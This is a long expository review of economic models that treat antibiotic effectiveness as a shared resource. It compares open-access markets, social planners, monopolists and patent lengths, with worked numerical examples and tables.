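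A firm gains nothing by holding back sales, because its competitors would use up the effectiveness it saved. Gaudet and Herrmann (2007), in the working paper of the same name, therefore assume that producers consider only the two things that affect demand today, the number of infected people and the drug's current effectiveness.

Boats stop entering an open fishery when fish become so scarce that the catch no longer covers the cost of the trip. An antibiotic doesn't cost more to make as it loses effectiveness, so rising costs cannot end its use. People stop using it when they no longer want to buy it, so a model of open access has to describe the buyers.

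### Who buys, and when they stop

In Herrmann and Gaudet's model, infected people differ in how much they value being healthy. This value, θ, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People don't know which strain they have, but they do know the drug's effectiveness, *w*, which is the probability that their strain is susceptible. If it is, treatment adds *r* to their recovery rate. (This *r* is the *a* in Herrmann's equation with a fitness cost.) The expected gain from treatment is *w*·*r*·θ, and a person buys the drug if this exceeds the price, *p*.

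The buyers are therefore the people whose θ is above p/(w·r). Because θ is spread evenly, they make up a fraction 1 − p/(w·r) of those infected. Free entry pushes the price down to the unit cost, *c*, so the treated fraction is

f = 1 − c/(w·r)

Suppose c/r is 0.2. When the drug works in 80% of infections, anyone with θ above 0.25 buys it, which is three quarters of patients. When it works in 40%, half of patients buy it. At 20%, even the person who values health most would gain no more than the price, so nobody buys it. These fractions don't depend on the number of infected people.

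Without a fitness cost, the depletion equation becomes

dw/dt = −r·f·w(1 − w) = −(1 − w)(r·w − c)

The last bracket shrinks to zero as *w* approaches c/r. If one unit of time is 1/*r*, effectiveness falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in 2.7 units, compared with 1.8 if everyone took the drug. It falls to 0.21 after another 4.1 units and never quite reaches 0.2. The market therefore leaves a fifth of the stock in place, but this remainder benefits nobody because no one will pay what the drug costs to make.

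### When patients do not pay the full price

Few patients in rich countries pay the full price of an antibiotic. If an insured patient pays only a share *s* of the cost, the treated fraction becomes 1 − s·c/(w·r), and use stops when w falls to s·c/r. In the table, c/r stays at 0.2.

| Effectiveness | Treated, patient pays everything | Treated, patient pays 10% | Treated, drug is free |
|---|---|---|---|
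| 0.8 | 75% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

As the patient's share of the cost approaches zero, so does the level of effectiveness at which use stops. In practice, a doctor would normally switch to another drug long before this one worked in only 2% of cases. The doctor's knowledge of resistance then limits use, and the price has almost no effect. Much the same is true of very cheap drugs even without insurance, because *c* itself is close to zero.

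### Why the planner can end with less effectiveness

Nkuiya and Herrmann (2013), in *Open Access to the Resource of Antibiotic Treatment Efficacy*, compared an open-access market with a planner's choice when resistance has no fitness cost. They found that the drug always ends up less effective under the planner than under open access, provided it was worth using at the start.

Their planner treats patients up to the point where

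w·r·(1 − f) = c + w·r·[μ(1 − w)/I + φ]

The left side is the expected gain to the last patient treated. The right side has the cost of the drug and, in square brackets, the two effects on other people. As in Laxminarayan and Brown's model, μ is the user cost per unit of effectiveness, *I* is the infected share of the population, and φ is the value of one more infection, which is negative. Buyers under open access ignore the whole bracket, so they use too much of the drug when the user cost is larger than the harm from infection, and too little when it is smaller.

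The balance between preserving the drug and reducing infection changes as the drug loses effectiveness. At first there are many future treatments to protect, and in Nkuiya and Herrmann's simulations the planner treats fewer people than the market does. Later, the user cost falls towards zero because little future use is left. But infections still do harm, so the planner keeps treating people after the market has stopped.

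With Nkuiya and Herrmann's baseline values, the planner stops treatment when effectiveness, *w*, is 57% of *c*/*r*. Health is worth 0.5 per unit of time to an average person, and an untreated infection reduces this by 80%, or 0.4. An extra case leads to others, but the excess dies away at a rate of 0.5 as infection returns to its usual level. With interest at 0.04, the total harm from an extra case is 0.4/0.54, or about 0.74. Treating the keenest patient just before the planner stops therefore brings a benefit of *w*·*r*·(1 + 0.74), and the planner stops when this equals *c*.

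If c/r is 0.2, the market stops using the drug when its effectiveness falls to 0.2, and the planner stops at about 0.115. Suppose the drug works in 15% of infections. The patient willing to pay the most gains 0.15*r* but would have to pay 0.2*r*, so does not buy it. Treatment also reduces the number of infected people, which is worth another 0.11*r*, for a total of 0.26*r*. The treatment is therefore worth giving, but someone other than the patient has to pay part of the cost.

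The 0.74 is more than other people gain. Buyers in the model consider only their chance of recovering now, so the benefit they ignore includes their own later health, which accounts for about 0.54 of the 0.74 for an average patient. If patients looked further ahead, the market would also use the drug for longer. The planner would still stop last, but by less.

Insurance can reverse the result. With the same values, if patients pay less than 57% of the drug's cost, the market leaves less effectiveness than the planner would.

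The final level of effectiveness is also a poor guide to how well either arrangement works. In Nkuiya and Herrmann's main simulation, which has two drugs, the cheaper one costs so little that its effectiveness ends at 0.0065 under the market and 0.0037 under the planner. Either way, the drug fails more than 99 times in 100. The two arrangements differ in how quickly effectiveness falls. The market treats more people early on, which reduces infection further at first, while the planner spreads treatment over a longer period and has fewer infected people later. Infection eventually returns to 71% of the population in both cases.

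### A drug that recovers

When resistance has a fitness cost, effectiveness can settle at a level where treatment continues forever. The user cost then never disappears, because there are always future patients to protect. Herrmann and Gaudet studied this case, which is why their result can go either way.

In any such steady state, the treated fraction has to equal the sustainable threshold, Δ/*r*, where Δ is the fitness cost. Setting the market's treated fraction equal to this threshold gives

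w = c/(r − Δ)

In the long run, a planner who keeps the drug in use has to treat the same fraction as under open access, and the same share of the population is infected. The two outcomes differ only in how well the drug works, so no one could tell a well-managed drug from one under open access by comparing long-run prescribing rates.

The table shows solutions to the planner's condition using the values in Herrmann's monopoly paper. Treatment adds 0.3 to the recovery rate, the fitness cost is 0.02, and the transmission rate is 60% per period. An untreated susceptible infection lasts about seven periods.

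| Interest rate per period | Unit cost of the drug | Effectiveness under open access | Effectiveness under the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.025% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

A patient planner gives more weight to future cures and so preserves more effectiveness. An expensive drug already has few buyers, so there is less overuse to correct. According to Herrmann and Gaudet, how the market's steady state compares with the planner's depends on the cost of production and on how much the drug improves recovery. For some values the two steady states are identical, although the market and the planner always take different paths to reach them.

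Herrmann chose an interest rate of 3% per period, which makes open access look too cautious. If an untreated infection lasts three weeks, a period is only about three days, and 3% every three days is far too high. An ordinary rate of 3% a year is about 0.025% per period. At that rate, the planner keeps the drug working in 96% of infections, while under open access the share falls to 36%. For short infections where resistance has a fitness cost, the model quite strongly supports the usual view that open access leads to overuse. The opposite result is more plausible for infections that last for years, where a period could be as long as a year.

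### Two drugs that share one stock

Nkuiya and Herrmann also let patients choose between two drugs of the same class, so bacteria resistant to one are resistant to both. In their simulation, the stronger drug adds 0.17 to the recovery rate and costs 0.004, while the weaker one adds 0.154 and costs 0.001. When effectiveness is 0.8, 77% of patients in the market buy the stronger drug and 23% buy the weaker one. At 0.4, the shares are 53% and 45%. Below about 0.19, nobody buys the stronger drug, because its extra power is not worth the price when it will probably fail.

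The planner stops using the drugs in the same order as under open access, but later. While both drugs are in use and the user cost dominates, the planner moves some patients from the stronger drug to the weaker one, and an equal number from the weaker drug to no treatment. The weaker drug therefore treats the same share of patients under both arrangements at any given level of effectiveness.

If the two drugs cost the same, neither the market nor the planner ever uses the weaker one. Laxminarayan and Brown's planner, by contrast, often uses two equally priced drugs together, because each drug in their model has its own stock of effectiveness and treating a patient with the second preserves the first. Drugs in a single class share one stock, so the only reason to use a weaker drug is that it costs less relative to the recovery it provides.

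In *Inducing optimal substitution between antibiotics under open access*, Herrmann and Nkuiya (2017) extended the comparison to a stock that recovers. Both drugs may then stay in use indefinitely, and a planner may let effectiveness recover far enough for the stronger drug to be worth using again. They found that open access does the most harm when the stock is nonrenewable, illness is costly and the discount rate is low. In the nonrenewable case, the planner also ends with less effectiveness than remains under open access. Open access can therefore be very wasteful even when it leaves more of the stock behind, because it uses too much too early.

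### The patient's best choice and everyone else's

Economists compare total welfare under two arrangements. Porco, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?*, asked the narrower question of whether each person would choose more treatment than is good for the community. They modeled the choice as a game in which each player decides how readily to seek treatment. Everyone's choices together determine how common the two strains are, but each player knows that their own choice has no noticeable effect.

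Porco and colleagues' first model is an SIS model with two strains, in which treatment usually cures a drug-susceptible infection but sometimes makes it resistant. Players want to spend as little time infected as possible, and the model leaves out side effects and the price of the drug. If the two kinds of infection last equally long, treatment always benefits the person who takes it, so everyone chooses as much treatment as possible.

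This is also good for the community. Suppose a person with the susceptible strain would infect three others in a fully healthy population, and a person with the resistant strain would infect two. Without treatment, a third of people are healthy at any time. As treatment increases, the healthy share rises to a half, at which point the susceptible strain dies out. Every remaining infection is then resistant, so further treatment has no effect, but fewer people are ill than before anyone used the drug. Porco and colleagues conclude that overuse cannot cause a tragedy of the commons in this model.

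The conclusion depends on the resistant strain spreading less easily than the susceptible one. If both spread equally well, treatment doesn't change the total number of infections in the long run. The model also treats all infections as equally bad, so it leaves out the harm of losing the ability to cure a dangerous case.

The second model corrects this by dividing infections into mild and severe. A mild infection may clear by itself or become severe. Doctors always try to treat severe infections, so the players choose only whether to treat mild ones. The players now want to spend as little time as possible severely ill. Treating a mild infection can stop it from getting worse, but if the treatment makes the infection resistant, the drug will not work if the infection becomes severe.

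In this model a person does best either by never treating mild infections or by treating them as fast as possible. When resistant and susceptible infections follow the same course, treating a mild infection can harm the patient only by making later treatment less effective. If severe infections were untreatable anyway, this harm could not occur, and treating mild ones would always help.

Porco and colleagues found five possible results of treating more mild infections. The result depends on how often treatment creates resistance and how well the resistant strain spreads.

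| Treatment creates resistance | Resistant strain spreads | Effect on the patient | Effect on the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Poorly | Better off | Better off |
| Often | Poorly | Worse off | Better off |
| Often | Well | Worse off | Worse off |
| Rarely | Well | Better off | Worse off |
| Rarely or often | Almost as well as the susceptible strain | None | None |

Only the fourth row describes a tragedy of the commons. The patient is very unlikely to develop resistance and so gets nearly all the benefit of treatment. But the rare resistant infection spreads to many other people, who cannot be cured if they become severely ill. In one numerical scenario of this kind, severe illness affects between 27% and 34% of people, depending on how much treatment they choose. Porco and colleagues picked the numbers to illustrate the range of outcomes and did not fit them to a disease.

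The second row describes the opposite conflict. Each person would like everyone else to take the drug, because this reduces infection, but would rather not take it themselves, to avoid the risk of resistance. Left to themselves, people would use too little. Porco and colleagues compare such conflicts to vaccination, where people may skip a vaccine once others' vaccinations have made the disease rare.

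In the last row, the susceptible strain has already died out. In the example Porco and colleagues map, treatment shortens a mild susceptible infection by one eleventh. A resistant strain therefore replaces the susceptible one completely if it spreads more than ten elevenths as well as the susceptible strain does without treatment. Once it has, more treatment makes no difference, although the treatment that caused the replacement may have done great harm.

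In one scenario, treating a mild infection benefits the patient when few others do it but not when many do, because patients who clear the susceptible strain soon catch the resistant one. When treatment is common, people therefore have a reason to treat less than their neighbours, which somewhat limits overuse.

Both models compare only the long-run results of different treatment rates. They leave out how long a drug keeps working and the infections it cures in that time, which matter most to Nkuiya and Herrmann's planner. They also assume that each person carries only one strain and that people use the drug only for the infection it is meant to cure.

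### Should some patients go untreated?

Specialist opinion supports the possibility of a tragedy more strongly than the models do. O'Brien, Blumberg and colleagues (2014), in *Antibiotic Use as a Tragedy of the Commons*, surveyed people who publish on infectious disease and received 1,530 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Of those who answered the question, 96% said antibiotic use could result in a tragedy of the commons, including 42% who said it always or typically does and 54% who said it does in certain circumstances.

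The same survey gives a reason not to defer entirely to its respondents. More than 90% of them thought that mass antibiotic treatment could not benefit even a society that had never used antibiotics. Trials had already shown that mass treatment for trachoma protects untreated people in the same communities, and the later AVENIR trial found fewer deaths among children. However, the question did not mention a specific disease, and respondents might have answered differently if it had.

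Foster and Grundmann (2006), in *Do We Need to Put Society First?*, set out the reasoning behind the majority view. They describe the benefit to society as the product of two quantities:

S(u) = I(u)·E(u)

Here *u* is the amount of antibiotic use, *I* is now the health benefit to individual patients, and *E* is the remaining effectiveness. In an invented example, *u* runs from 0 to 1, *I* is u(2 − u), which is greatest when *u* is 1, and *E* is 1 − u/2. If patients get all the treatment that helps them, the benefit to society is 0.5, but it would be 0.59 if use were a third lower.

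Ending useless prescriptions only brings antibiotic use down to the level that is best for individual patients. Reducing it further means withholding treatment from people it would help. Foster and Grundmann conclude that halting the rise of resistance may be possible only if some patients go untreated. They suggest first withholding antibiotics for mild bacterial infections that usually clear by themselves, or strictly limiting the use of new drugs and those that act against many kinds of bacteria. If antibiotics were close to losing all effectiveness, doctors might have to reserve some drugs for life-threatening infections.

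The illustration leaves out the benefit of stopping infections from spreading, on the assumption that treatment does little to stop them. The answer in this invented example depends on that assumption. When patients use as much as they prefer, the last bit of treatment does almost nothing for them and reduces the benefit to society by half a unit per unit of use. If each unit of use also prevented at least half a unit of illness in other people, cutting that use would make society worse off.

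Foster and Grundmann do not claim to have shown that the conflict exists. They say the true shape of *E* is unknown, and they include a best case in which moderate use hardly reduces effectiveness and no patient has to go without. They also acknowledge that treatment can stop an infection from being passed on. Their conclusion is strongest for infections where this effect rarely matters.

### Which uses make a tragedy of the commons?

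A use of antibiotics is a tragedy of the commons only if it benefits the patient, depletes a stock that others need and does little to protect those others from infection. Much of the depletion can happen in commensals and other bacteria that the drug was not meant to treat, an effect researchers call bystander selection.

Bystander exposure is very common. *Potential impact of outpatient stewardship interventions on antibiotic exposures* cites an estimate that, for eight of nine kinds of bacteria that can cause disease, more than 80% of exposure to common antibiotics outside hospitals happened while the bacteria were living harmlessly in the body. *Frequency of bystander exposure to antibiotics for enteropathogenic bacteria among young children* found a similar pattern in poorer countries, where almost all exposures of children's gut bacteria happened when the bacteria were causing no symptoms.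 Most often, the child was being treated for a respiratory infection.

Gonorrhoea is a poor example of the tragedy of the commons as long as the drug still works and patients would otherwise remain infectious. *Investigating the cause of increased tetracycline-resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae in England, 2016–20* cites an estimate that only 28.6% of its exposure to tetracyclines in the United States in 2011 came from treating something else. The rest came from treating gonorrhoea itself, and curing a case prevents others. If the price deters people from getting treatment, too few may be treated in a market. Treating trachoma also brings large benefits to others.

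Bladder infections fit the description of a tragedy of the commons much better. *E. coli* from the patient's own gut causes most of them, and they rarely pass directly between people. An antibiotic relieves the patient but protects hardly anyone else, and it favours resistant *E. coli* in the gut, which can spread to other people. Preventive antibiotics before surgery are similar. In both cases the patient has a good reason to take the drug, so better information alone would not remove the conflict between the patient's interest and everyone else's.

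Mild ear and throat infections fall in between. Some are contagious, so treating them benefits others, but many clear up on their own. They most resemble the mild infections in Porco and colleagues' second model, where the conflict arises if treatment rarely creates resistance and resistant bacteria spread well.

Antibiotics given for viral illness use up effectiveness without protecting the patient. *Potential impact of outpatient stewardship interventions on antibiotic exposures* reports estimates that between 23% and 40% of US antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals may be inappropriate. If a doctor knows an illness is viral, prescribing an antibiotic harms the patient, through side effects and wasted money, as well as the community. In Porco and colleagues' terms, this is not a tragedy of the commons, because nobody has to give up anything to stop it.

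Often the doctor does not know whether an infection is bacterial. Suppose a patient with a cough has a 5% chance of a bacterial infection, and curing it would be worth $140 to the patient. The expected gain is $7, so it makes sense for the patient to pay $5 for a course of antibiotics. If curing a bacterial infection spares other people $4 worth of illness, the expected benefit to them is only 20 cents. The user cost is still $3 because of bystander selection. Society therefore pays $8 for an expected benefit of $7.20.

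The $3 user cost is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. *Bystander Selection for Antimicrobial Resistance* (Morley, Woods and Read, 2019) describes the health risks of exposing bystander bacteria as largely unquantified. In the example, the just-in-case prescription would not be a tragedy of the commons if the user cost were below $2.20. A test that ruled out a bacterial infection would also end the conflict, since the patient would have no reason to buy the drug.

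## Would a patent holder conserve effectiveness?

Unlike competing sellers, a firm with a patent on an antibiotic has a reason to conserve the drug's effectiveness while the patent lasts. If it sells fewer courses this year, the drug will work better next year, and the firm can charge patients more for it. Tisdell made an early version of this argument in the 1982 paper on techniques that wear out with use. According to Herrmann, Tisdell argued that a monopoly may use such a drug just as a planner would.

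However, a monopolist also charges more than its costs, which reduces use whether or not the drug needs saving. In the earlier example, a course costs $5 to make and has a user cost of $3, so a planner would charge $8. Suppose patients' willingness to pay is spread evenly between $0 and $11. A monopolist who ignored the user cost would charge the same $8 as the planner, while one who counted it would charge $9.50, which is too much.

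### Two periods, one seller

*Antibiotic resistance, drug prices, and entry* (Jia and Ma, 2026) replaces the SIS equations with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Patients may need the drug in either of two periods. The more people take it in the first period, the more it costs to treat someone in the second, because resistant infections need more medicine and more care.

Let *q*1 and *q*2 be the shares of patients treated. In the numerical example that Jia and Ma use, the last patient treated values the drug at 1 − *q*. Treatment costs nothing in the first period and 0.5·*q*1 in the second. A planner treats patients in the second period as long as the benefit covers the cost. In the first period, each extra treatment makes all *q*2 later treatments more expensive by 0.5, so its user cost is 0.5·*q*2. The planner therefore sets

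1 − q2 = 0.5·q1

1 − q1 = 0.5·q2

which gives *q*1 = *q*2 = 2/3. Competing firms charge only the current cost, which is zero at first, so everyone takes the drug. Treatment then costs 0.5 in the second period, and only half of patients buy it. A monopolist chooses *q*1 and *q*2 to maximise its profit over the two periods,

q1(1 − q1) + q2(1 − q2 − 0.5·q1)

and sells 0.4 in each. The table shows the total surplus, which is the value of all treatments minus their cost, and how much of it patients keep.

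| Who decides | First-period use | Second-period use | Total surplus | Kept by patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.667 | Depends on prices |
| Competing firms | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| A monopolist charging per course | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| A monopolist selling subscriptions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0 |

The monopolist who charges per course conserves too much and does worse than competition. Market power alone would reduce first-period sales to 0.5, which is already below the best level, and counting the user cost reduces them further. In this example, a monopolist who ignored the second period when setting the first price would produce a total surplus of 0.59, more than one who took it into account.

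Competition still produces the larger total if the 0.5 is replaced by any other positive number, however damaging that makes resistance, as long as the damage rises in proportion to use. Monopoly can produce the larger total if the damage comes suddenly. Suppose the drug stays fully effective unless more than 90% of patients use it, and is useless afterwards if they do. Competition ruins it in the first period, for a total of 0.5. A monopolist sells to half of patients in both periods, for a total of 0.75. Even then, patients keep only 0.25 under monopoly, compared with 0.5 under competition.

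Jia and Ma work out when patients could prefer a monopoly. They compare what patients would gain in one period if the drug were free with what they would gain in one period from a monopolist who ignored the future. If the first amount is at least twice the second, patients never do better under monopoly, because even if competition ruins the drug after one period, they have already had the first amount. If the first amount is less than twice the second, monopoly leaves patients better off under some patterns of resistance. In the example, the amounts are 0.5 and 0.125, so competition is always better for patients.

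The opposite case requires a few patients to value the drug far more than the rest. Suppose that in each period 10 patients value a course at $700, 90 at $70, 700 at $10 and 200 at almost nothing, and that the drug stays effective if 800 courses are used in a period but not if 1,000 are. Competing firms give it away, so patients gain $20,300 in the first period and the drug then stops working. A monopolist makes the most money by selling 800 courses at $10, so patients gain $12,300 in each period, or $24,600 over two periods. This pattern of demand is plausible because antibiotics save a few lives and shorten many mild illnesses. But a firm that could charge hospitals more than pharmacies would take much of the gain for itself.

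### Paying for access instead of courses

Under the subscriptions in the last row of the table, patients pay a fee before they know how badly they will need the drug, and the firm later supplies it at no further charge to those who would benefit enough. The firm can set the fee equal to everything patients expect to gain, so it profits most by making the total gain as large as possible. It therefore chooses the same quantities as the planner, and the only problem with the monopoly is that the firm keeps the whole gain.

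Jia and Ma also consider competing drug plans that limit their members' use in the first period. People would normally rather stay outside such a plan, buy the drug without limits and let members conserve it. To attract them, a plan has to offer something else, such as better coordinated care. In the example, everyone joins if these extra services are worth at least 0.056 per person, and use falls to the planner's level. If they are worth only 0.02, about 70% of people join, and first-period use falls from 1 to 0.86.

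This result assumes that the plans act together, with each restricting its members as much as would make sense for a single plan covering all their members. A small plan deciding alone would restrict much less, because it would bear the burden of its restrictions but share the benefit with all the other plans.

### Profits from continued infection

Curing a patient prevents further infections, which a social planner counts as a benefit, but the firm that sells the cure loses future customers. Mechoulan's *Market structure and communicable diseases* (2007) studied an infection that treatment might eradicate. According to Herrmann, the planner in that model eradicates the infection if possible, while a monopolist lets it persist. Mechoulan still concluded that reviving an expired patent might benefit society if resistance would otherwise rise enough.

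*Strategic Dynamics of Antibiotic Use and the Evolution of Antibiotic-Resistant Infections* (Albert, 2015), a draft of a paper published in 2021, found a similar conflict among antibiotic prescribers. In Albert's model, patients pay a healthcare provider a fixed fee whether or not they receive an antibiotic. They choose a provider based partly on how readily it prescribes antibiotics and partly on how much they like the provider. The provider pays for the drugs, and Albert assumes it cares only about profit.

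A provider with no competitors prescribes too little, even though the fixed fee prevents it from overcharging. Prescribing less saves money on drugs, keeps the drug effective so that a visit remains worth the fee, and leaves more people infected. With Albert's main parameter values, resistance spreads if more than 20% of infected people receive the drug. If treatment stays above that level, infection settles at 37.5% of the population. If the provider keeps treatment below 20%, the drug becomes fully effective again, but infection settles between 37.5% and 62.5%.

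With a very large number of providers, each one prescribes to every patient, because a patient who was refused would go elsewhere. Resistance then takes over completely. Two providers prescribe more than a single provider would, but still have some reason to preserve the drug's effectiveness. In one of Albert's simulations, welfare was highest with 190 providers. Albert did not fit the parameters to a real market, so this figure has little meaning outside the simulation. With the same parameters, unlimited competition under a constant cap on prescribing gave about 1% higher welfare. Neither extreme is necessarily best, because a single provider benefits from infection and a thousand providers ignore resistance.

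### As the patent runs out

Herrmann's monopolist is a manufacturer that sells to the same kind of patients as in the open-access model. At each moment, the firm treats the fraction *f* of infected people at which

a·w(1 − 2f) = c + a·w[μ(1 − w)/I + φ]

The left side is the revenue from one more course, where *a* is how much treatment adds to the recovery rate. On the right, *c* is the cost of the course, and the terms in brackets are the value to the firm of the effectiveness the course uses up and the infections it prevents. For a planner φ is negative, but for the firm it is positive because infected people are its market. Both terms therefore lead the firm to sell less.

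If the patent never expired, the firm would eventually treat the sustainable fraction of patients, which is 6.7% with Herrmann's parameter values. Effectiveness would settle at 0.57, compared with 0.36 under open access and 0.21 under a planner. The large gap between the firm and the planner again depends on Herrmann's very high interest rate. At 3% a year, the same formulas give about 0.99 for the firm and 0.96 for the planner, so a permanent patent would conserve a renewable drug about as much as a planner would, at least in the long run.

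Patents expire, and the firm earns nothing from any effectiveness that remains afterward. If the drug is new and highly effective, its price starts high and falls as effectiveness declines. If the patent is long enough, the price then stays for a while at or near the level a permanent monopolist would charge. Economists call this pattern a turnpike because the best route for a long journey often joins the motorway early and leaves it only near the end.

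As expiry approaches, the firm has less and less reason to protect the drug. It lowers the price and sells more, and effectiveness falls. On the last day it behaves like a firm that ignores the future entirely and charges

p = (a·w + c)/2

Generic producers then take over, the price falls to *c*, and the number of patients treated exactly doubles. With Herrmann's values of 0.3 for *a* and 0.1 for *c*, and effectiveness of 0.5 when the patent expires, the firm's last price is 0.125 and it treats 17% of patients. At the generic price of 0.1, 33% of patients buy the drug. Both shares are well above the sustainable 6.7%, so generic producers continue a depletion that began while the patent was in force.

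### Would a longer patent help?

In 1995, the US Office of Technology Assessment discussed longer patents for antibiotics as a way to make firms take resistance into account. Congress did not adopt the idea then, but a law in force since 2012 gives new antibiotics for serious infections five extra years of exclusivity.

Herrmann simulated extending a patent that lasts 200 periods. A 1% extension improved welfare, but extensions of 2.5% or more reduced it. A longer patent slows the loss of effectiveness, but the higher price leaves more people untreated and able to infect others. Herrmann's explanations of when an extension helps are not fully consistent, but both the simulations and the paper's conclusion indicate that it helps when infection is relatively low.

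These figures are of little use for judging the effect of an extra five years. If a period is three days, 200 periods are about 20 months, and a 2.5% extension is about two weeks. Herrmann also assumes that the firm doesn't expect the extension. A firm expecting it would postpone its final burst of sales.

Eswaran and Gallini, in *Can Competition Extend the Golden Age of Antibiotics?*, derive the patent length at which two effects on a monopolist's sales cancel out. Its high price makes it sell too little, and the approaching expiry of its patent makes it sell too much. Suppose a drug will be useful for four periods, demand is 1 − *q* as before, and each unit sold reduces what patients will pay in later periods by a third of a unit. The best policy is to sell 0.5 in each period. A firm would sell 0.33 with a four-period patent, 0.43 with a two-period patent, and 0.5 with a one-period patent,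 so the best patent lasts one period. If the reduction were half a unit instead of a third, the best patent would last two periods.

Tisdell's monopolist can therefore match the planner, but only if its patent is the right length. A longer patent would make the firm conserve too much. Eswaran and Gallini assume that a tax keeps generic sales at the right level after the patent expires. They also leave out the spread of infection, which is the reason longer patent extensions do harm in Herrmann's analysis.

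There is little direct evidence on whether patent holders conserve their drugs. Eswaran and Gallini cite methicillin, which was under patent from 1960 to 1977. In US intensive care units, the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections resistant to it rose from 20% in 1987 to 45% a decade later. They infer that there was almost no resistance while the patent lasted. Low resistance in that period is consistent with a firm conserving the drug, but also with a firm making no attempt to, because resistance rises slowly at first even under constant use. They also note that resistance to many other antibiotics appeared within a few years of launch, or even before launch.

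### Rivals who draw on the same stock

A patent covers one drug, while several drugs may share one stock of effectiveness. Jia and Ma report that by 2022 no firm had more than a third of US sales of broad-spectrum penicillins. If a firm held back sales of one drug in such a class, most of the benefit would go to its rivals. Herrmann acknowledges that strong cross-resistance could leave a patent holder with no influence over the quality of its own product.

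*Innovation and Antibiotic Use within Antibiotic Classes* (Herrmann, Nkuiya and Dussault, 2013) models a firm with a patent on a new drug and generic producers that sell an older drug of the same class in a different market. The two drugs do not compete for customers, but both deplete the same stock of effectiveness. When the patent holder saves some effectiveness, the generic drug also works better, so more people buy it and use up part of what the firm saved.

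The generic drug makes the patent holder act as if it faced a higher interest rate. In the main simulation, the ordinary rate is 4% per period. The generic adds about 3 percentage points when effectiveness is at its starting level of 18.5, in the simulation's own units, and nearly 8 once it has fallen to 12. The firm gains less from protecting effectiveness as more of it is used up.

Herrmann and colleagues give the example of quinolones, which farmers used to prevent infections in livestock. This use could also make bacteria in people resistant. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew approval for giving one quinolone, enrofloxacin, to poultry in their water. A firm selling a quinolone for people could not have ended that use by raising its own price.

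One response would be a broader patent, which would let the first firm keep related drugs off the market. Eswaran and Gallini argue that a rival can sometimes reduce resistance instead. Its drug harms the first drug through cross-resistance, but it also takes some of the first drug's customers. If a planner chooses how much of each drug to use, or if patents are of the ideal length, the second drug reduces resistance to the first when

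cross-resistance / own resistance < effect of rival's sales on price / effect of own sales on price

Suppose a course of the rival drug does 30% as much damage to the first drug's effectiveness as a course of the first drug itself, and an extra unit of the rival's sales lowers the first drug's price by 50% as much as an extra unit of the first drug's own sales. Competition then slows resistance, because 30% is below the limit of 50%. If both arrangements have the same patent length, the limit halves to 25%, so competition speeds up resistance.

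In 2002, Laxminarayan reached the opposite conclusion, favouring broad patents. Eswaran and Gallini point out that this result came from assuming identical drugs. Under that assumption both ratios are 100%, so the stricter condition is not met. Eswaran and Gallini's own result is most relevant to drugs that treat the same illness but work in different ways. In some laboratory experiments, *E. coli* that evolved resistance to one antibiotic became more sensitive to another. In such cases, using the second drug could help preserve the effectiveness of the first.

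Antibiotics that doctors see as substitutes therefore need not have the same owner. Common ownership is most useful for close copies, which have nearly complete cross-resistance, but many firms can make these drugs once the patent expires.

### New drugs as new deposits

Drug companies can develop another antibiotic, much as a mining company can open another mine when its ore is running out. Eswaran and Gallini cite an estimate that bringing a new antibiotic to market costs nearly $1 billion and takes more than ten years. If a replacement were certain to arrive in time, its cost would limit the value of preserving the old drug. For example, if a drug provided 500 million courses before a $1 billion replacement was needed, its average user cost would be at most $2 a course. This limit does not apply if researchers might fail to find a replacement.

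A new antibiotic also does not always add a new stock of effectiveness. For decades most new antibiotics were analogues, drugs that belong to an existing class and share at least part of its stock. Herrmann and colleagues model a patent holder that chooses how different to make its drug. A more distinct drug costs more to develop but loses less effectiveness to generic use of the old one. In their main simulation the firm chooses a drug with almost no protection from generic use, since a course of the generic depletes the shared stock slightly more than a course of the new drug does. With a longer patent or a richer market, the firm develops a more distinct drug.

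Jia and Ma's two-period example can be extended to show why a monopolist might introduce a new drug too late. Suppose a second drug, as good as the first was when new and with no cross-resistance, could be ready for the second period. A planner could then treat everyone in both periods, raising the total surplus from 0.667 to 1, so the new drug would be worth developing at any cost up to 0.333. The monopolist would pay at most 0.10, because its profit would rise only from 0.40 to 0.50. Its profit would rise less than the surplus because it would not receive most of the patients' gains and its high prices had already preserved more of the old drug's effectiveness.

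With a longer series of drugs, the delay is not certain. Herrmann describes a 2005 study by Fischer and Laxminarayan of a monopolist who controls all present and future antibiotics, uses them up one after another, and pays a fixed cost to introduce each. They found that the monopolist may use the current drug faster or slower than a planner would, and so introduce the next one too early or too late, depending on how many drugs remain to be developed.

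New drugs may come from a rival instead. In another version of Jia and Ma's model, a rival has a drug that is worth 1.5 times as much to each patient as the old one and is unaffected by resistance to it. The rival enters in the second period if it can recover a fixed cost. It will earn more if the old drug has become expensive to use, so the first firm can keep the rival out by conserving the old drug.

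If the rival's fixed cost is 0.228, the first firm reduces its first-period sales from 0.4 to 0.30, and the rival stays out. If the cost is 0.196, the first firm would have to sell almost nothing to keep the rival out, so it sells 0.44 and lets it in. Resistance is lower when the rival stays out, but so is total surplus, which is about 0.53, compared with about 0.65 after paying the rival's fixed cost when it enters. Letting a rival in does not always increase resistance. The first firm has less reason to limit resistance because it expects fewer sales in the second period, but it also has more reason to do so because a cheaper product would help it compete for those sales.

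Competition normally reduces profits, and so the reward for developing a drug. Eswaran and Gallini show that profits need not fall if patent length also changes. In their four-period example, a monopolist with the ideal one-period patent earns 0.25. Suppose a second firm develops a drug, use of each drug creates half as much resistance to the other as to itself, and sales of each affect the other's price half as much as its own. The ideal patents now last two periods, and each firm earns 0.28. Resistance to each drug builds up no faster than before, and patients receive a third more treatment in total.

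The extra profit comes from doubling the patent length, since a monopolist with a two-period patent would earn 0.43. The example also requires the two firms to cooperate in limiting cross-resistance without fixing prices, which a competition authority would struggle to police. It still shows that the best patent for conserving a drug may earn its holder much less than the longest patent would.

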